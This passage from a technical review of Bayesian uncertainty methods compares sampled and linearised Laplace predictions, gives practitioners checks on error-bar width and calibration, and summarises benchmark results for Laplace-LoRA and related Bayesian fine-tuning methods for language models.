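| CIFAR-100 | 0.937 | 0.916 | 0.987 | 0.904 | 0.885 |

On the first two datasets, the flow closed the whole gap to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The distributions over the weights also became much closer, with the discrepancy falling from 0.418 to 0.012 on Fashion-MNIST. But temperature scaling, which doesn't use a posterior, did at least as well on both datasets.

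Flows need little computation for a last layer. With five functions, one epoch of flow training took about 3.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card, and 20 epochs were enough. A flow that started from a standard normal distribution instead of the Laplace Gaussian needed about ten functions to predict as well, which took 53% more time. Kristiadi and colleagues consider the method to need too much computation for all the weights of a large network. Their experiments therefore show that a better posterior improves sampled predictions for a last layer, but a last layer doesn't have the nonlinearity that makes sampling collapse.

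### Does the posterior have to follow the curve?

Laplace diffusion, VIKING and the tubular method all run the original network with randomly drawn weights, and their accuracy stays close to or above that of the MAP network. This suggests that sampling itself is not the problem.

They are also evidence against the view that sampled predictions are poor because of the mismatch between a GGN posterior and the original network. In the two-weight example, restricting the GGN Gaussian to the direction $(1,1)$ makes its sampled predictions almost exactly right, even though the restricted Gaussian still comes from the linearised network and so the mismatch remains.

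A distribution can account for the network's geometry without being curved itself. VIKING's Gaussian is straight, as is the tubular method's noise around the MAP estimate. Both limit how far the weights move in directions where the network curves. Dampening and a larger prior precision do this too, but with less control over which directions they narrow. However, a short straight Gaussian misses weights further along the curve. This doesn't affect the prediction in the two-weight network, because all the weights on the curve compute the same function. It does affect the prediction if weights along the curve give the same outputs on the training data but different outputs elsewhere.

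Bending the draws could in principle keep that uncertainty, but the benchmarks do not show that it does. The image tests of Laplace diffusion omitted the null space, and the tubular path added almost nothing on CIFAR-100. The path had more effect when David adapted a CIFAR-100 network to CIFAR-10 with little data. Using the whole path instead of noise around the best single point raised the average variance of the predicted probabilities from about 0.0009 to 0.0023. The NLL was 0.647 in both cases, so the extra disagreement between the sampled networks neither improved nor harmed the predictions.

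## How should a practitioner judge a model's reported uncertainty?

A practitioner can't tell from an error bar alone why it is wide or narrow. It may be wide because there was little relevant training data, or because the Gaussian over the weights covers settings that fit the data badly. It may be narrow because the data determine the answer, or because someone raised the prior precision until the accuracy recovered. A few checks help distinguish these cases, and most need no retraining.

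### Checks on the trained network

A practitioner can start with the training points, where the answers are already known, and compare the MAP network's predictions with the original network's predictions averaged over draws from the Gaussian. In regression, the practitioner can divide the difference by the noise standard deviation. In the two-weight network $f=w_1w_2$, the gap between the MAP prediction of 0.99 and the sampled mean of 0.49 is five noise standard deviations. In classification, the practitioner can compare the two predictions' accuracy and NLL on the training set.

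A small difference between the average sampled prediction and the MAP prediction is normal, since even the exact posterior's average rarely equals the MAP prediction. A large difference means that the Gaussian covers weights that the data rule out, so its sampled error bars don't measure uncertainty from a lack of data. Passing this check shows little about new inputs, because a Gaussian of almost zero width would also pass. Linearised regression always passes because its mean is the MAP prediction.

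Monte Carlo noise could also cause a difference. A practitioner can check this by repeating the comparison with four times as many draws, which halves the noise. The noise also affects the error bar: if the outputs are roughly Gaussian, a standard deviation estimated from ten draws is typically off by about 24%, compared with 2% for 1,000 draws. Once the results stop changing as draws are added, they describe the Gaussian approximation accurately, but the approximation itself may still be wrong.

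The practitioner can next compute the sampled and linearised variances from the same Gaussian at the same inputs, leaving the noise variance out of both. If the sampled variance is much larger at training points, the likely cause is the network's curvature along directions that the data barely constrain. A difference at new inputs is harder to interpret, because linearisation can miss real uncertainty there.

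A practitioner can also rebuild the curvature matrix from half the training data, keeping the trained weights fixed. At an input with many similar training points, uncertainty due to limited data should grow by a factor of roughly $\sqrt2$. If the sampled error bar hardly changes there, something other than the amount of data determines its width. The test is uninformative far from the data, where even a correct error bar may not change.

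Finally, a practitioner can vary the prior precision without retraining. The table shows the results for the two-weight network, whose exact posterior has a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.10 under the original prior precision of 1.

| Prior precision | Sampled mean | Sampled standard deviation | Linearised standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
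| 100 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

In the last row, the sampled and linearised predictives agree with each other and with the MAP network, yet the error bar is less than half the correct size. The two predictives can agree just because the Gaussian is narrow, so their agreement doesn't prove that either is right.

During the sweep, a practitioner can record the fit on training data and the error bars at inputs far from it. If the fit recovers only when the distant error bars have nearly vanished, the reported uncertainty mostly reflects the tuning. If several settings score about equally well on validation data but give very different error bars, the data haven't determined their width, and reporting the range is more honest.

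### Checks that need another run or other data

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can provide a reference for a smaller version of the model with the same prior and likelihood. A practitioner can run several chains from different starting points and compare their predictions rather than their weights, because different weights can compute the same function. If the predictions differ between chains, the chains haven't converged and can't serve as a reference.

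If an approximation disagrees with a converged Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run on a small model, it is a poor approximation to that model's posterior. Agreement is weaker evidence about the full network, which may be deeper and have many more unconstrained directions. A run over only the last layer takes less computation, but it can't reveal errors caused by nonlinearity in the earlier weights. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also doesn't test the prior, and even an exact posterior can have misleading error bars if the prior is poor.

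A practitioner can run a gap test by holding out the middle of one input's range, or a whole hospital or time period, and retraining the model. The error bars should widen in the gap. They should also score the model on a random split, because a model with wide error bars everywhere can also do well in a gap, as sampled Laplace did on one of the datasets Foong and colleagues used. A model that does well in one gap may still do badly in another.

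Testing on shifted data shows whether calibration carries over to a different kind of input. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight language model Llama 2 on elementary science questions and added linearised Laplace uncertainty. With Laplace, the ECE was 0.064 on science questions and 0.247 on law questions. The NLL on law was 1.74, better than the MAP model's 2.12 but worse than the 1.39 from giving each of the four answers a probability of 25%. The Laplace approximation reduced the overconfidence, but someone who had checked only the science questions would still have trusted the law answers far too much.

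### Why calibration and ranking do not validate the width

*Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) points out that a calibrated model can be wrong at particular inputs, because calibration averages over inputs and the errors can cancel. For example, a model might predict 70% for two equally sized groups of patients whose true rates are 50% and 90%.

Confirming that the average prediction is correct doesn't test the spread of the sampled predictions. Suppose half the sampled networks give an input a 60% chance of being positive and the other half give it 80%, while in a second model the two values are 40% and 100%. Both models average 70%, so they get the same ECE and NLL, although the second has three times the spread. Two independent labels per input could distinguish the models, because the chance that both labels are positive is 50% under the first and 58% under the second, but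 most datasets have only one label per input. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) makes this point and adds that, without a ground truth, researchers usually test epistemic uncertainty indirectly.

Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, proposes a stricter criterion called epistemic calibration. It groups inputs by the whole distribution of sampled predictions and requires the average to match the observed frequency in every group. This can expose a model that is calibrated overall but wrong whenever its draws disagree. Hoarau also states the criterion in terms of variance: the variance of the draws must equal their mean squared distance from the true frequency $p$. For draws $\phi$ with mean $m$, however,

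$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p-\phi)^2\bigr]=\text{Var}[\phi]+(p-m)^2$$

The variance cancels, and the condition reduces to $m=p$. Both models in the example pass if the true rate is 70%, so this criterion doesn't validate the width either.

In regression, calibration on data similar to the training data tests the sum of the noise variance and the model's variance, so overestimating one and underestimating the other can leave the total correct. The mistake may appear only far from the training data, where the model's variance should dominate.

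Researchers often use out-of-distribution detection instead. According to *probly* (2026), it most commonly serves as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, recommends model uncertainty as the "premier method" for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. But the usual score, the AUROC, depends only on how the inputs are ranked by uncertainty, not on the size of the error bars.

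Detecting unfamiliar inputs also differs from measuring epistemic uncertainty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) notes that with enough ordinary data, the posterior collapses and epistemic uncertainty disappears, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. A correct posterior can therefore be a poor detector. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) adds that the AUROC depends on the kind of shift, so a high score on one set of unfamiliar images may not carry over to another.

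Simulation tests the width of the model's intervals more directly. A practitioner can generate many datasets from a known function, refit the model to each, and count how often its 95% interval for the function contains the true value. The result applies only to functions and noise like those in the simulation.

### What Laplace software offers

Most of these checks take only a few lines of code. Daxberger and colleagues' library works with PyTorch, and laplax, by Weber and colleagues, works with JAX, another framework for neural networks. At its release in 2025, laplax offered full, diagonal and low-rank covariances but not KFAC. Users can choose the prior precision by maximising the marginal likelihood or by optimising a score such as the NLL, using grid search or gradient descent.

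Weber and colleagues tried all four combinations on a small sine regression. The table gives the lowest and highest NLL for each covariance.

| Covariance | Linearised | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.51 to 1.44 | 2.12 to 4.36 |
| Low-rank | 0.50 to 1.38 | 2.39 to 2.87 |
| Diagonal | 0.77 to 2.58 | 1.02 to 2.54 |
| Full, last layer only | 0.45 to 1.53 | 0.54 to 1.83 |

Sampling performed worse than linearisation with the full and low-rank covariances, whichever tuning method was used. With the diagonal covariance, tuning mattered more than the choice between sampling and linearisation.

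The last row is a useful control because the two predictives should differ there only by Monte Carlo noise. But their NLLs differed by 0.07 to 0.30 under the same tuning method. When the marginal likelihood sets the prior precision, the choice of predictive shouldn't affect that precision, so the likely causes are too few draws or a difference in the code. Users can run the same control on their own models. If the gap remains as the number of draws grows, the two predictions use different settings or the code has a bug.

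### Fine-tuned language models

A Gaussian over all the weights of a large language model is impractical, so recent work concentrates on low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction:

$$W=W_0+BA$$

The inner dimension of the product, called the rank, is often 8. A rank of 8 leaves about 6 million weights to train in the 7-billion-weight Llama 2.

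If both $A$ and $B$ are uncertain, the correction multiplies uncertain weights, just as $w_1w_2$ does. Doubling $B$ and halving $A$ leaves the model unchanged, so every adapted layer has the conditions that make sampling fail. Laplace-LoRA, the method from *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, puts a KFAC Gaussian over both matrices and predicts with the linearised network.

Readers should check what a method samples before relying on a claim that sampling works better, because the terminology can mislead. In the Laplace-LoRA experiments, "Monte Carlo sampling" beat the probit formula and the Laplace bridge, but the samples were logits from the linearised network, not weights. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) cites this result in support of sampling from the Gaussian posterior over the parameters, which the experiments didn't test.

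Other methods run the original network with sampled weights. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them with Laplace-LoRA. The table gives the paper's results for the smallest model (0.6 billion weights) on difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Method | Uncertain weights | What sets the width | Prediction | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
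| Ordinary fine-tuning | None | Not applicable | One run | 3.96 | 0.363 |
| Temperature scaling | None | Not applicable | One run | 1.06 | 0.084 |
| Laplace-LoRA | $A$ and $B$ | Curvature and prior precision | Linearised | 1.03 | 0.057 |
| TFB | $A$ | A limit on the change in training loss | Sampled | 2.03 | 0.224 |
| ScalaBL | One scale factor per rank | Variational training | Sampled | 1.02 | 0.122 |
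| BLoB | $A$ | Variational training | Sampled | 0.90 | 0.045 |

The three sampled methods never multiply two uncertain matrices within a layer, and two of them train on sampled weights. Both features should protect against the collapse that affects sampled Laplace predictions, so BLoB's lead is not evidence that sampling from the Laplace-LoRA Gaussian would work.

The width of TFB's error bars depends on a tolerance that the user sets. TFB increases the noise in $A$ until the NLL on a chosen dataset changes by more than this tolerance. Samplawski and colleagues used the training data and a tolerance of 0.3%. The resulting spread reflects how much noise can be added within that tolerance, so a tolerance of 3% would give wider error bars from the same data.

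Laplace-LoRA can also make a model underconfident. On easier science questions, a model with 1.7 billion weights had an ECE of 0.159 with Laplace-LoRA and 0.084 without it. Its accuracy was 90%, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.10 of the 0.159, and the rest must come from underconfidence.

Temperature scaling is worth including in every comparison. It came close to the best Bayesian methods in the table, and Samplawski and colleagues recommend it to anyone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier and has validation data. They also found that Bayesian methods helped most with small training sets, and all methods performed more similarly as the number of examples grew from 160 to about 10,000. When they added heavy noise to medical scans, the Bayesian methods gave higher uncertainty on their mistakes than ordinary fine-tuning did, but temperature scaling was again competitive.

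The Bayesian methods other than Laplace-LoRA had a clearer advantage in active learning, where a model's predictions determine which examples people label next. But that comparison changed both the type of method and the rule for selecting examples. The Bayesian methods selected examples on which their sampled predictions disagreed, while the single-model methods selected those with the highest entropy.

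The methods' computing requirements differ mainly at prediction time. Fitting Laplace-LoRA added only 1–5% to the memory for fine-tuning Llama 2. Linearised predictions also need derivatives, and Samplawski and colleagues found that they took far more memory than any other method, with the gap growing for larger models. The sampled methods needed no more memory than a single model, but ran the whole network ten times. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) also uses ten draws. With so few draws, error bars in this field often carry noticeable Monte Carlo noise. *BaLoRA* (2026) can merge its average correction into the original weights, which makes the mean prediction as fast as ordinary LoRA, but a single run doesn't show the spread of predictions. In *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), Lin, Guan and colleagues report that training takes about 1.2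 times the resources of ordinary LoRA.

The prior precision usually comes from a search after fine-tuning. Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, estimate it beforehand. One change in the weights affects every training example, so it makes the pretrained model's errors on different examples correlated. For residuals $r_n$ and $r_m$ and gradients $g_n$ and $g_m$,

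$$\mathbb{E}[r_nr_m]\approx\theta\,g_n^\top g_m,\qquad n\neq m$$

A least-squares fit over all pairs gives $\theta$, the prior variance of each entry of the correction, and the prior precision follows from it. According to one analysis, the best precision falls with the square root of the rank, so quadrupling the rank should halve it. On RoBERTa-large, an older language model, the estimate gave better NLL and calibration than the marginal likelihood did. The estimate is also a useful check on tuning. If the tuned precision is far above the estimate, the tuning may be compensating for a poor posterior.

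### Test-time adaptation and scientific models

Test-time adaptation updates a trained model on unlabelled data from its new environment. Corrales and Ríos Insua (2026), in *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation*, report that most methods start from a single weight setting, and they propose a Laplace approximation as an alternative. Many methods adapt only the normalisation layers or the last layer. When only the last layer is adapted, comparing sampled and linearised predictions gives no information about the posterior. The usual training objective rewards confident predictions whether or not they are right, so rising confidence during adaptation is not evidence of accuracy, which can be tested only with labelled data from the new environment.

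For scientific models, *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* samples the original network but varies its weights in only a few directions of high curvature. For a network with about a million weights that predicts concrete strength, three directions were enough for 90% intervals to reach their target coverage on held-out data. However, the method adds directions until it reaches that target on the same data, so the coverage is not an independent test. The method also divides the log-likelihood by the number of training points, which stops the error bars from narrowing as data accumulate. Their width therefore no longer indicates whether more data would help.

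The same paper also compared draws with the trained network for a model that generates molecules. With its trained weights, the network produced 8,692 valid molecules in 10,000 attempts. With weights sampled along three directions, it produced 4,435. Under the ordinary Bayesian scaling, it produced 8,732, but these molecules barely differed from the trained network's.

A practitioner should add the noise variance to the model's predictive variance before checking how often its intervals cover observations. In a sine regression with 1,000 training points and ordinary scaling, linearised 95% intervals covered only about 40% of held-out points, which the paper treats as overconfidence. But those intervals describe uncertainty about the function, while the held-out points also contain noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 50 directions and 1,000 points, the average linearised variance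 on the training data can't exceed 5% of the noise variance. At that limit, two standard deviations are about 0.045, and only about 35% of noisy observations would fall that close to even a perfect prediction.
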